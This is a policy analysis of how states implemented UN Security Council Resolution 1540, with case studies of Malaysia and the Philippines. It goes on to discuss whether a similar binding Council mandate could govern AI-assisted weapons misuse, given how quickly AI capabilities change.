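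The September 11 attacks would have led some of those states to ratify the convention even if the Council had not acted. But Resolution 1373 removed a reason not to ratify, since a government that refused would still have had to make terrorist financing a crime. Many states brought the convention's prohibitions into national law by ratifying it, so some of the financing laws that the 1540 Committee recorded are a delayed result of Resolution 1373.

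Resolution 1540 had no comparable effect on membership. According to Spence, the Chemical Weapons Convention grew from 154 parties in October 2003 to 164 in June 2004, but most of the new parties must have decided to join before the Council voted. By February 2005 it had gained only three more. The Biological Weapons Convention has added fewer than two parties a year since 2004. The resolution's wording may be part of the reason. Resolution 1373 urged states to join treaties, whereas Resolution 1540 asks them to promote the treaties "to which they are parties" and does not directly ask other states to join. There were also fewer states left to persuade.

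The two routes have helped each other more with the content of laws. Betancourt and Calero, writing in the UNICRI issue (Betancourt is a senior officer at the OPCW), point out that Resolution 1540 does not define a chemical weapon. The convention's definition covers any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, and drafters implementing the resolution can borrow it. The resolution has probably also influenced laws written to implement the convention. In 2011 Cambodia gave the OPCW the text of a law that prohibits chemical, nuclear, biological and radiological weapons together. The convention required only the chemical part, and Resolution 1540 is a plausible reason for the wider scope.

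The Council created the general duty quickly, but for chemical weapons the definition, much of the wording and the lawyers who reviewed the bills came from a much slower treaty.

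## Why national laws take years, and what shortens the delay

Malaysia's government took almost six years to send parliament a bill for the export-control law that Resolution 1540 called for, and parliament passed it in about a month. In the Philippines, a bill reached Congress five years after the Council's vote, but Congress took another six and a half years to pass one. The 1540 Committee's totals don't distinguish between the two delays, though different remedies would have shortened them.

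### What a government has to do

A country's mission in New York sends a new resolution to the foreign ministry, which rarely controls factories, ports or laboratories, so the government has to choose which ministry will lead. For export controls, Malaysia and the Philippines chose the trade ministry, whose usual job is to help companies sell abroad.

The lead ministry then has to find out what existing law covers. Malaysia already had relevant powers in separate statutes on poisons, pesticides, customs, atomic energy and animal imports, among others. Lawyers can start drafting a bill once officials know where the gaps are. The bill goes to the cabinet and then to parliament.

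A statute may still have no practical effect on the day it passes. The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) let a minister set the starting date by notice in the official gazette. Ministers also have to issue regulations on forms, fees and deadlines, and a list of controlled goods precise enough for customs officers to use. Malaysia's list includes triethanolamine, a common shampoo ingredient that is also used to make nitrogen mustard, a chemical weapon. An officer can learn little from the list about whether a particular shipment is dangerous, so a licensing office needs technical staff to assess the buyer. Police and customs officers also need training, and prosecutors can't bring a first case until officers catch someone breaking the rules.

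The official whom a government names as its point of contact for the resolution is the natural person to keep work moving across these ministries. Gahlaut (2022) surveyed these officials for the Stimson Center in *1540 Points of Contact (POCs)*. About 55% of those who answered spent less than a tenth of their working time on the role. Just over half had received no briefing on the resolution when they started, and most of that group never got one later. Only 39% had any guidance from their government on what the role included. The survey drew 34 replies, none of them from South or East Asia, so the percentages are rough. Most of the officials without guidance said that its absence had not affected their work, although Gahlaut suspects that some overrated their own performance.

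### Malaysia, 2004 to 2011

Malaysia had an obvious reason to act early, since the Khan network had bought centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory. Yet in its first report to the 1540 Committee, in 2004, Malaysia said it "does not require assistance in implementing" the resolution. *Malaysia's Export Control Law*, by Lieggi and Sabatini, notes that Malaysia conceded in the same report that it had no comprehensive export controls on the weapons covered by the resolution and that its existing trade rules served mainly economic purposes. The government saw controls on exports and transhipment (moving cargo between ships or aircraft on the way to another country) largely as a threat to growth.

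The delay became more damaging over the next few years. When Dubai tightened its controls under American pressure, traffickers sent more goods through Malaysian ports. Between August 2008 and early 2010, American prosecutors brought or won at least six cases involving US military technology that had passed through Malaysia. The United States was already helping Malaysian officials draft rules and plan a licensing system, Japan was inviting them to regular seminars, and an EU programme was paying for workshops on legal drafting. But in February 2009 the US ambassador said publicly that Malaysia needed "the political will to give priority to this set of policies".

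Najib Razak became prime minister that April and wanted warmer relations with the United States. President Obama was to host a Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010, and governments were expected to bring commitments, which diplomats called "house gifts". Malaysia's cabinet approved the bill on 26 March 2010, and the lower house passed it on 5 April. On the eve of the summit, the government announced that it had enacted the law, although the upper house did not pass it until 6 May.

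The king gave his assent in June, and ministers issued the main regulations on 31 December. The Act came into force the next day with five sets of subsidiary legislation, according to Hamzah's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a law firm's guide. Officials first enforced it for nuclear goods, then for the other listed goods from 1 April 2011. Online applications opened in July 2011, which may be why Malaysia told the OPCW that the law took effect that month. Customs began validating permits in March 2012.

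Worries about trade also shaped how officials applied the law. Transhipment had been the main foreign complaint, but the government exempted about 95% of transit and transhipment of strategic goods from permits. The exemption covered goods that stayed in a free commercial zone for no more than 30 days, and it did not apply to 13 countries, including Iran and North Korea.

### The Philippines, 2004 to 2020

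In a leaked cable from early 2009, the US Embassy in Manila (2009) reported that the Philippines was drafting comprehensive export controls "at our urging". The country was not a major producer of sensitive goods, but the embassy considered it a weak link because armed groups in the south had ties to Al-Qaida. The drafting went quickly. American officials paid for a legal workshop in Manila in January 2009, and members of both houses of the Philippine Congress had filed matching bills by May, according to a later embassy cable.

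The proposals failed in two Philippine Congresses, according to the tax advisers WTS (2021). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and sponsors have to file them again in the next one. In May 2015 the sponsor of a new bill complained that other countries in the region had legislated while "our country was left behind" (Senate of the Philippines, *Sponsorship Speech Senate Bill No. 2762*, 2015). The sponsor added that several agencies ran separate controls and that no system covered all the goods on the export-control groups' lists.

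President Benigno Aquino of the Philippines signed the Strategic Trade Management Act on 13 November 2015. Less than three weeks later, the government sent a copy to the 1540 Committee (Permanent Mission of the Philippines to the United Nations, *Note verbale dated 1 December 2015*, 2016). The Committee's experts could then enter the Act in the Philippine matrix, although exporters could not yet apply for permission under it.

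The Act gave the government six months to issue implementing rules, according to Digest.ph's *An Act Preventing the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The WTO's list of national trade laws dates those rules to 25 September 2018, more than two years after that deadline. About 40 agencies helped write them, according to the Strategic Trade Management Office's *2020 Annual Report* (2020). The Act had created this office within the trade department. In 2018 the office gave one company permission to provide services connected with nuclear technology. It opened registration to exporters in general in October 2019 and began taking applications for export authorisations on 1 July 2020, under its *Memorandum Circular No. 20-26* (2020). By January 2021 it had registered 23 businesses and issued two authorisations, according to its *Announcement to All STMA Covered Persons* (2021).

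| Stage | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote to a bill in parliament | 5 years 11 months | about 5 years |
| Bill to signed law | 2 months | about 6 years 6 months |
| Signed law to main regulations | 7 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Regulations to general export licensing | up to 3 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Total | 6 years 11 months | 16 years 2 months |

The Philippine office scheduled controls on transit, transhipment, re-export and financing for 2025, and on imports and other related services for 2028, when it hopes to be "fully-functional". Paragraph 3(d) of Resolution 1540 has required most of these controls since 2004. The re-export rules seem to have arrived roughly on schedule, since PhilBizNews reports a circular on export, re-export and reassignment that took effect in December 2025.

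Enforcement has also begun. *Philippine Strategic Trade Management Updates*, a presentation by the office's director (Sacedon-Dimayacyac, 2024), lists cases of attempted export without authorisation and of companies using fake authorisations.

### Which explanation fits

Lack of capacity is the usual explanation for the delay. Lieggi and Sabatini attribute weak implementation across Southeast Asia to a shortage of money and technical skill, and note that governments there called the resolution an unfunded mandate. This fits the Philippines after 2015, where the government had a law but needed more than four and a half years to write the rules, staff an office and open it to exporters. The explanation is much weaker for Malaysia, which turned down help in 2004, later received a good deal of it, and had a working permit system about a year after the cabinet approved the bill.

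Some governments may have delayed because they thought the danger was elsewhere, which is plausible for a small island state with no chemical industry. But Malaysia knew by 2004 that traffickers had used one of its factories and still took another six years to pass a law, so awareness of the risk was not enough to bring quick legislation.

Vague standards slowed Malaysia and the Philippines less than one might expect, because both could draw on lists from export-control groups. The item numbers on Malaysia's list show which group each entry came from, and the Philippine sponsor used the same groups' lists to measure the gap in the law. Vagueness probably did more harm where there was little to copy. The 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) found that only 41 states had outlawed private work on delivery systems for nuclear weapons,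 one more than in 2011. It attributed this partly to the lack of any non-proliferation or counter-terrorism treaty covering those systems. At most 41 states controlled the transport services used in illicit trade.

Political reluctance best explains the longest waits in both countries. The evidence in Malaysia is that the bill reached parliament within days of a summit at which the prime minister wanted something to announce. The ambassador's remark about political will also suggests reluctance, though he represented the government that was pressing for the law. "Reluctance" may be too strong a word for the Philippines, where the bills seem to have lost out to other business in Congress, with no sign of an organised campaign against them.

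In these two cases, the timing of a law's passage depended on its priority, and in the Philippines the time it then took to begin working depended on capacity. Both countries are trading economies that the United States cared about, and the balance between priority and capacity may be different elsewhere. A state with few government lawyers could give the bill high priority and still take years to pass it.

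### What the Committee can do about a slow government

The 1540 Committee has few ways to raise a bill's priority. It works by consensus, so any one of its fifteen members can stop a decision. In August 2025, it still had no approved programme of work for that year. In the United Nations' record of a Council meeting that month, *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the American delegate blamed China for blocking the programme and Russia for keeping the Committee's experts away from events, particularly those with Western sponsors or on sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. China's delegate rejected the accusation. Russia's delegate argued that the Committee must keep strictly to its mandate and that giving it functions of "control and oversight" was unacceptable. The experts were not shut out altogether, since the 1540 Committee (2025) counted 27 events it had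 taken part in during the year to October 2025.

The experts visit a country only when its government invites them. They made 21 visits between 2011 and April 2016, including seven in 2015, but only four in the year to October 2025. In 2016 the matrices showed 110 states with 150 or fewer of 332 possible measures. At four visits a year, the experts would need more than 27 years to visit each of those states once. An invitation also suggests that a government is already interested, so the experts are least likely to visit the countries that have done nothing.

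During the 2016 review, Council members discussed letting the experts propose visits on their own initiative. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* lists this among the contentious issues, along with fears of "naming and shaming" and of burdening small countries that pose no risk. The fear of naming and shaming is reasonable because the matrices depend on information from governments, but by avoiding public criticism the Committee gives up the kind of pressure that the Financial Action Task Force applies.

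The same dispute returned in 2022. In February Russia warned against letting the Committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge", according to Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022). On 14 November Mexico, which chaired the Committee, circulated a draft resolution to renew the mandate, with an annex on the experts' responsibilities. Russia objected to the annex and to a paragraph urging the equal participation of women, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*. After negotiations that Security Council Report describes as difficult, the Council unanimously adopted a text without the annex on 30 November, the day the old mandate ran out. The American delegate said he was "disappointed that one council member blocked efforts" to make the Committee more effective. The Council did tell the Committee to review its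 internal guidelines (United Nations, 2022).

The Committee must also approve appointments to the Group of Experts. The three vacancies in March 2026 left six experts to update the matrices, so each had about 32 countries to cover instead of the 21 they would have had in a full group.

### Asking for help

The Committee also tries to match states' requests for help with offers from other governments and organisations. Security Council Report counted 14 requests and 45 offers between 2011 and 2016, but very few of the offers both addressed a request and led to help. The 1540 Committee's slightly later figures are 15 states asking and 51 positive responses. Most of the responses did not address what the state had asked for, and a third only mentioned projects already under way or made help conditional on finding more money. Of the 47 states that had registered as providers, eight had answered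 another state's request.

The requests may have been part of the problem. Many African governments asked for help with every aspect of the resolution at once, and a donor with a budget for training customs officers can do little with such a broad request. Some governments also could not take up the offers they received. Much of the assistance, including American and European work in Malaysia, bypassed the Committee and went mainly to a few countries.

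Thirty-five states asked for help between the 2016 review and 2022, more than twice as many as in the previous five years. In November 2024 the Committee approved changes to its matching procedure meant to pass on requests and deliver help faster. Only five new requests arrived over the following year, too few to show whether the new procedure works better.

### What seems to have speeded things up

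For the 2016 review, the Group of Experts compared states' attendance at events on the resolution with their recorded measures, and found that states that took part more had done more to carry out the resolution. Self-selection could explain much of this correlation, because a government already writing a law has a good reason to send someone to a workshop. Officials who meet the experts can also point out existing laws that the matrix had missed.

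The 1540 Committee made a similar connection in Africa, where recorded measures rose by 10 percentage points between 2011 and 2016 while the Committee worked more closely with the African Union. But states that started with few measures gained about 12 points on average worldwide, so Africa's rise was no faster than expected from its low starting point. Eastern Europe also gained 10 points, although it started at about 70% and states with high starting levels typically gained only 4. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional security body, was running a programme on the resolution there. Several of those countries were also joining the EU or hoping to, which gave them another reason to tighten their controls.

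Regional coordinators appeal to small states because one specialist can serve several governments. The Caribbean Community appointed a coordinator for the resolution, and by 2016 the Organization of American States planned to do the same. Recorded prohibitions in Latin America and the Caribbean rose by 18 points over those five years, though it is unknown how much the coordinator contributed. The African Union took a different approach in April 2016, when it helped bring possible donors together in Addis Ababa with 12 of the 16 African states that had asked for assistance.

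National action plans may help when an official has little time and no instructions. A plan sets out which ministry will do what, and the next official can continue the work from it. By October 2025, 39 states had sent the Committee such plans. The Philippine licensing office's own schedule to 2028 serves a similar purpose, and at least part of it has been met on time.

Model laws and drafting help clearly save time, but drafting is where the Philippines and Malaysia lost the least time. The Philippines went from a workshop to filed bills in four months. A template could not have got those bills through Congress, and Malaysia's bill moved only when a prime minister wanted it passed by a certain date.

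### Where a Council decision takes effect in days

Some Council decisions affect private people almost at once. When the Council orders states to freeze a named person's assets, many governments can act under a statute that their parliament passed years earlier for this purpose. In Britain, the United Nations Act 1946 lets ministers carry out measures short of armed force that the Council calls on the country to apply under Article 41. They do this through an Order in Council, a form of legislation that needs no vote in Parliament and can create offences and penalties. For most sanctions, Britain now relies on a 2018 Act, under which regulations can apply automatically to anyone the UN lists.

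Britain also used the 1946 Act for a legislative resolution, Resolution 1373. A British order on terrorist funds was in force on 10 October 2001, 12 days after the Council's vote. In January 2010, the UK Supreme Court quashed the 2006 order that had largely replaced it. Ministers had allowed the Treasury to freeze assets on reasonable suspicion, which went further than Resolution 1373 required. The court held that such a serious interference with people's rights needed Parliament's clear approval. Parliament passed an emergency law about two weeks later.

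That judgment matters for Resolution 1540 because the resolution leaves each state to decide its own offences, penalties and control lists. When the Security Council lists someone for sanctions, it settles the details itself, and ministers only have to apply them to the person named. The more a government has to decide for itself, the stronger the case for asking its parliament. In many countries, the constitution also allows only the legislature to create serious crimes.

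| Duty in Resolution 1540 | Could ministers act under a standing statute? | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold state support | Usually no new law needed | Little |
| Stop financing | Yes, for named people and groups | A general offence covering everyone else |
| Outlaw making or possessing weapons | In some countries | A vote in parliament elsewhere |
| Control exports | Yes, if an export law already exists | A licensing office and technical staff |
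| Police the border | Often, under customs law | Training and detection equipment |
| Account for and protect materials | Ministers could issue the rules | Inspectors, records and secure storage |

A standing statute would have helped with the toxin company in the laboratory example only if it let ministers create a serious criminal offence, or if the company was already on a sanctions list, which a new company with no record would not be.

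Export controls are the best candidate for quick action, provided the law and the licensing office are already in place. In 2023 the Philippine trade department issued a circular requiring authorisation for exports of certain electric motors. It relied on a clause on unlisted goods in the 2015 Act, so Congress did not have to vote again. Exporters could apply to a licensing office that had been open for less than three years.

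## Whether early adoption helps when AI capabilities change within months

A few diplomats and scholars have proposed extending Resolution 1540 to artificial intelligence. They mainly object that the resolution leaves AI out, and none of them cites the Council's speed as a reason to use it. That argument comes from the 2004 debate about the resolution. Waiting for national laws did less damage then than it would with AI, because nerve agents and reactor fuel change slowly.

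### Proposals for a 1540-style rule on AI

In a statement to the Council after it adopted Resolution 2663, the United Arab Emirates warned that private groups might use AI to help them obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. The UAE said the Council should "stay ahead of this curve", and it wanted governments and technology companies to develop safeguards together.

In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) makes a fuller proposal, that the Council widen Resolution 1540 to cover explicitly AI's effect on the development and spread of these weapons, with guidelines on how states should carry out the new provisions. Punzi thinks the resolution already covers autonomous systems designed to deliver such weapons, because it defines "means of delivery" to include unmanned systems specially designed for that use. Punzi sees a gap for dual-use AI, arguing that the resolution deals only with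 things made for the purpose of spreading weapons. That reading is too narrow, because the resolution also covers "related materials", which include listed dual-use goods and technology.

Morocco made a similar suggestion in the Council itself in September 2025. Its delegate said the Council could consider an approach like Resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of non-state actors and terrorist groups, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026).

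Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* contains the most detailed plan, with two options for the Council. The Council could amend Resolution 1540 by adding AI to the definitions, extending the 1540 Committee's mandate to digital technologies and requiring states to report on private AI development that affects national security. Or it could adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies, with controls on access to cloud-based training and international oversight of private developers. Nicolini mentions speed only as a drawback of the second option, which "could take years to negotiate". An amendment would avoid some of that delay, though Nicolini expects technologically advanced states to resist it.

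Nicolini also argues that AI cannot count as related materials, because states have always taken the term to mean items such as precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. That may describe their practice, but the definition includes "technology" on national control lists. A state that listed the parameters of certain AI models could therefore argue that paragraph 3 already required it to control them. Other states could leave them off their lists, so controls would differ between countries.

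*UNSCR 1540*, from the research organisation Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), counts rapid advances in AI among the new threats and concludes that states need to carry out the existing resolution fully and everywhere.

Suppose the staff of the company making a toxin in the laboratory example get their instructions from an AI model. Paragraph 2 already obliges the state to make their work a crime, whether they learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. The resolution does much less about the model's developer. Paragraph 2 covers assistance, but in most legal systems a developer that knew nothing of the company's plans would probably not count as an accomplice. A useful new AI mandate would have to fill that gap by requiring developers, for example, to test models for dangerous capabilities, block dangerous requests and protect model parameters from theft.

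### What the rule would have to keep up with

In late 2023 OpenAI rated the risk of AI-assisted creation of such weapons as low. Punzi explains that this meant its models gave people roughly what they could already find with a search engine. Less than two years later, in its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated a new product as having high capability in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

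Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had taken a similar step two months earlier. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would help people with basic technical training make these weapons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that leading models could now give better advice on laboratory problems than experts with doctorates.

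These findings are about knowledge, and a person with excellent advice still has to obtain materials and equipment and do the work. A company's precautionary rating also does not establish that anyone could succeed. But the findings show how quickly an official text on AI can go out of date. A Council resolution drafted in late 2023 on the assumption that chatbots were no better than search engines would have needed revision before most legislatures had a bill to consider.

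METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do, provides a more general measure of pace. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table converts some periods in the history of Council mandates and treaties into doublings at that rate.

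| Period | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 to the first British order on terrorist funds | 12 days | 0.1 |
| Deadline for first reports under Resolution 1540 | 6 months | about 2 |
| Drafting of Resolution 1540 | 7 months | about 2 |
| Council vote to general export licensing in Malaysia | 6 years 11 months | about 23 |
| Council vote to relevant laws on record in 140 states | 7 years | about 23 |
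| Adoption time of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention | 9 years | about 30 |
| Council vote to general export licensing in the Philippines | 16 years 2 months | about 54 |

This comparison of pace does not forecast anyone's ability to make a weapon, because METR's tasks do not measure laboratory skill or access to materials. There is also little reason to expect the trend to continue for seven years. Twenty-three doublings over that period would multiply a time horizon by more than eight million, from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that would take about four thousand working years.

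The mismatch would remain even if AI progress slowed sharply. If time horizons doubled only once a year, they would still grow 128-fold in the seven years it took for 140 states to have laws in place. Some of those laws were older than the Security Council vote.

### Why an early vote might achieve little

Council resolutions are hard to update, and the Council has never rewritten the duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 of Resolution 1540. Punzi notes that later resolutions have expressed concern about non-state actors exploiting rapid advances in science and technology, but those resolutions add no duty specific to AI.

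That stability suits a ban on making toxins, but it would be a problem for a rule that had to specify which AI models it covered. The EU's *AI Act* (2024) presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Such a threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power. The European Commission can change the figure without a new act. If the Security Council put such a threshold into a resolution, changing it would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

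Broader wording would avoid the number but would be open to interpretation. Nicolini would add "machine-learning algorithms" to the definitions in Resolution 1540. The phrase covers spam filters and translation software as well as the systems that worry governments. Each ministry would have to decide what the phrase meant, as ministries had to do with "appropriate" and "effective" after 2004.

Most of the work would remain after the law passed. The Philippines took more than four and a half years after passing its export-control law to begin licensing exporters in general, even though it could copy other countries' lists of controlled goods. A licensing office for AI would have few such lists. Its staff would need to decide which software to control, judge whether a buyer's stated purpose was true, and find a way to detect transfers. Customs officers would have nothing to inspect because,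 as Nicolini points out, AI models can cross borders as cheap copies, unlike nuclear material or nerve agents.

The strongest reason for doubt is that a law on testing frontier AI models would have almost nothing to regulate in most of the 193 UN members. Such a law would apply mainly to the companies that build the models, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. If the US federal government, California, the European Union and China had good rules, the lack of a law in a country with no developers would matter little for testing. Malaysia and the Philippines, by contrast, mattered to Resolution 1540 because traffickers can ship goods through almost any port.

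These governments have not waited for the Council. The table shows how long three sets of rules took from first proposal to the day they began to apply.

| Rules | First proposed | Began to apply | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI services | April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 year |
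| The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |

The three differ considerably in what they require. China's measures apply to services offered to the public in China and mainly concern content and security assessments. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, although the act as adopted delayed the Commission's fines for another year.

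China and California took between four months and a year to produce rules that companies had to obey, while Resolution 1540 took seven months to produce an instruction to governments. Even the EU, which had to negotiate among its member states and with its parliament, finished in less time than Malaysia took to carry out the resolution's export controls. A binding Council mandate could still help, because a legislature can weaken its own law at any time and the mandate would oblige the state to keep some kind of rule. But the United States and China could each veto a mandate stricter than it wanted.

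### Why gaps in other countries still matter

The argument from geography works best for models that stay on their developers' computers. It is weaker for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. After the download, the developer can no longer refuse a request, close an account or see what the user is doing. People can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. The rules of the developer's home country may decide whether the company releases the parameters, but afterwards the authorities in the user's country are best placed to act.

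In the laboratory example, the toxin company could download an open-weight model in either state. The first state could still prosecute the company for making the toxin, but the second would have no offence to charge. Regulating AI developers in California would not change that. For this kind of misuse, the universal duty to outlaw the weapon, which the Council imposed in 2004, is as useful now as it was then.

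Gene synthesis raises a similar issue. Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories abroad. Some check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. If only some countries require these checks, a customer turned away by a careful supplier can look for a less careful one. AI makes this gap more serious if it helps people work out how to use the DNA. A universal duty to require screening would close the legal gap, but states would again need inspectors and technical staff to enforce it.

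Resolution 1540 already covers part of this trade. The Australia Group's lists include genetic material from certain pathogens, so its members can require a licence before a company exports it. But export licences don't cover domestic sales, and states outside the group can use different lists. A short, specific Council decision on this trade might achieve more than a general resolution on AI, because it would name a product, an industry and a check that some companies already carry out.

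Rules that don't name a technology can also remain applicable as technology changes. Britain's Biological Weapons Act dates from 1974 but would still apply to the toxin company. The Stimson Center presents the adaptability of Resolution 1540 as a lesson for future rules on cyberspace. The Council could create a similar duty for AI by requiring states to make developers on their territory take effective measures against weapons misuse. Ministers could then update the details under standing statutes.

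A duty that does not mention particular models or tests will go out of date slowly, but officials will take longer to agree on what it requires. A precise duty would be quicker to turn into law but more likely to be out of date by the time it was enacted. The choice is easy for conduct such as making a toxin, because that conduct hardly changes, but neither option looks good for the testing of AI models.

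The strongest argument for the 1540 approach is that it controls materials. If AI makes expert knowledge easier to obtain, more of the remaining difficulty will be in getting pathogens, precursors and equipment. The controls in paragraph 3 work the same way whatever a buyer has learned from a model, and they should become more valuable as AI improves. They are also the least complete part of the resolution. In 2022, about two fifths of the possible measures for securing materials were on record, along with about half of the possible border and export controls.

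This supports VCDNP's conclusion more than it supports adopting a new resolution. A state that drafted a biosecurity law now under its existing duty would get most of the protection that an AI mandate could offer against someone trying to assemble a weapon. A new resolution might give the work higher priority, as the 2010 summit in Washington did for Malaysia's bill, but the Council could also call attention to the existing duty without a new resolution.

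The practitioners' argument for starting early still holds, but how much an early start helps depends on what the law regulates. Imposing a duty to control pathogens in 2027 instead of 2032 would add five years of protection. But a law that regulates a particular kind of model may still be obsolete by the time it takes effect, even if it takes effect five years sooner.

### Forty months of Council meetings on AI

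All of these arguments depend on the Council acting quickly, as it did on Resolution 1540. So far it has not acted quickly on AI. The table lists its main activities on the subject from the first formal meeting to November 2026, including general texts on technology.

| Date | Activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First formal meeting on AI, organised by the United Kingdom | Discussion only |
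| December 2023 | Informal meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation | Discussion only |
| October 2024 | Meeting on scientific developments | Presidential statement, not binding |
| December 2024 | Briefing on AI, organised by the United States | Discussion only |
| April 2025 | Informal meeting on safe and trustworthy AI | Discussion only |
| September 2025 | First open debate on AI, organised by South Korea | Morocco suggests a 1540-style approach |
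| December 2025 | Joint statement on AI by four members | Not a Council text |
| September 2026 | Informal dialogue on AI and conflict prevention | Discussion only |
| September 2026 | Meeting on terrorism | Presidential statement, not binding |
| November 2026 | First meeting of an informal expert group on technology | No power to bind states |
| November 2026 | Open debate on conflict resolution and technology | Discussion only |

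By March 2026, the Security Council had issued only one text on technology as a subject in its own right, the presidential statement of October 2024. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members and does not bind states. According to Security Council Report, the members weakened this one during the negotiations. They removed language encouraging the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports on particular conflicts, along with references to expert advice and partnerships with scientists. They also dropped a reference to anticipating the effects of new science and kept only a commitment to take those effects into account.

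At the end of 2025, Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The four committed to keep following the subject but, as the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* explains, took no direct position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center considers this caution useful because it lets interested members monitor the risks without a fight over jurisdiction. The caution also suggests that even a sympathetic minority thought it could say little.

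The presidential statement of 11 September 2026 was closer to the subject of Resolution 1540 because it dealt with terrorism. It was the Council's first on terrorism in five years and followed reportedly tense talks over the wording on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies and called on states to cooperate against it.

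News reports conflict on whether the Council mentioned AI that day. The Xinhua account mentions the internet and drones but not AI. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a passage that names AI, and calls the text a press statement. The difference does not change anyone's obligations, because neither a press statement nor a presidential statement can require a state to pass a law.

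Forty months after its first formal meeting on AI, the Council had not adopted a binding resolution on AI. Counting from Morocco's suggestion would be fairer, since the earlier meetings did not discuss a specific rule. Fourteen months have passed since that suggestion, already twice as long as the Council needed for Resolution 1540.

### Whether the Council could still move quickly

The history of Resolution 1540 gives supporters some grounds for patience. The Council also let more than eleven years pass then, but moved within months once the United States wanted a rule, so a long period of talk does not prove that the drafting would be slow.

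AI lacks a sponsor. Morocco has no veto and could not persuade the other members as the United States and Britain did. Security Council Report finds that the permanent members disagree widely. Russia has questioned whether the Council should take up AI as a broad theme, and the United States opposes more centralised international approaches to governing it. Brazil, which is not a permanent member, has warned against treating too much of the subject as a security matter. Egypt, speaking about cyber threats in 2024, said that states should not use the Council as "a legislative body".

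The Council would probably agree most easily on misuse by private groups. In the 2025 debate China urged it to prioritise the risk of terrorists, extremists and organised criminals misusing AI. Britain organised the first meeting, and France joined the statement of December 2025. A resolution limited to non-state actors would also not restrict the permanent members' own military use of AI, just as Resolution 1540 did not restrict their nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States might still refuse, but they would have fewer reasons to than with a general resolution on AI.

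The Charter is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Before using Chapter VII, the Council would have to decide under Article 39 that AI misuse threatens the peace. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the uncertain meaning of that article for AI among five practical gaps in the Council's work. But the Council has interpreted threats broadly before. In 2014 it decided that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was one, as Security Council Report notes. If the members wanted to act on AI-assisted weapons, they could also rely on their determination about weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540.

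Some institutional preparation has begun. In March 2026, Security Council Report recommended an informal expert group on technology, partly because interested members could set one up without a resolution or unanimous support. In September, the Center on International Cooperation thought the permanent members were too divided to create a formal body. The informal group first met on 18 November, according to a later instalment of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group cannot adopt a resolution, but it may help members understand the subject and perhaps write a better one.

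The Council's record on small arms shows how long such preparation can last. The Council first debated them as a separate subject in 1999, adopted six presidential statements by 2007, and did not pass a resolution on them until 2013. At METR's current rate, those fourteen years would contain about 47 doublings. Small arms are a less alarming subject than biological weapons, and states were developing rules for them through the General Assembly at the same time, so this case probably exaggerates the delay. At the other extreme, the Council adopted Resolution 1373 only 17 days after an attack. A similar AI disaster might produce an equally quick vote, but the rule would come too late to prevent that disaster.

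### Whether treaties are doing any better

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024) is the obvious comparison. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and it let states from other regions take part in the negotiations and join the treaty. The negotiating committee first met in April 2022. Governments adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, with the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU among the first to sign.

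That was quick for a treaty, but signing did not bind the signatories. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It had not done so by the end of 2025, three years and eight months after the talks began. The period is longer if counted from 2019, when an earlier committee started studying the idea.

The convention would also do little about the laboratory example. It mainly protects people's rights when governments and companies use AI, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Even if every signatory ratified it, none would have a specific duty to stop a private group from using AI to make a toxin. The convention is useful as a test of speed, but it is not evidence of whether states would accept a treaty on weapons misuse.

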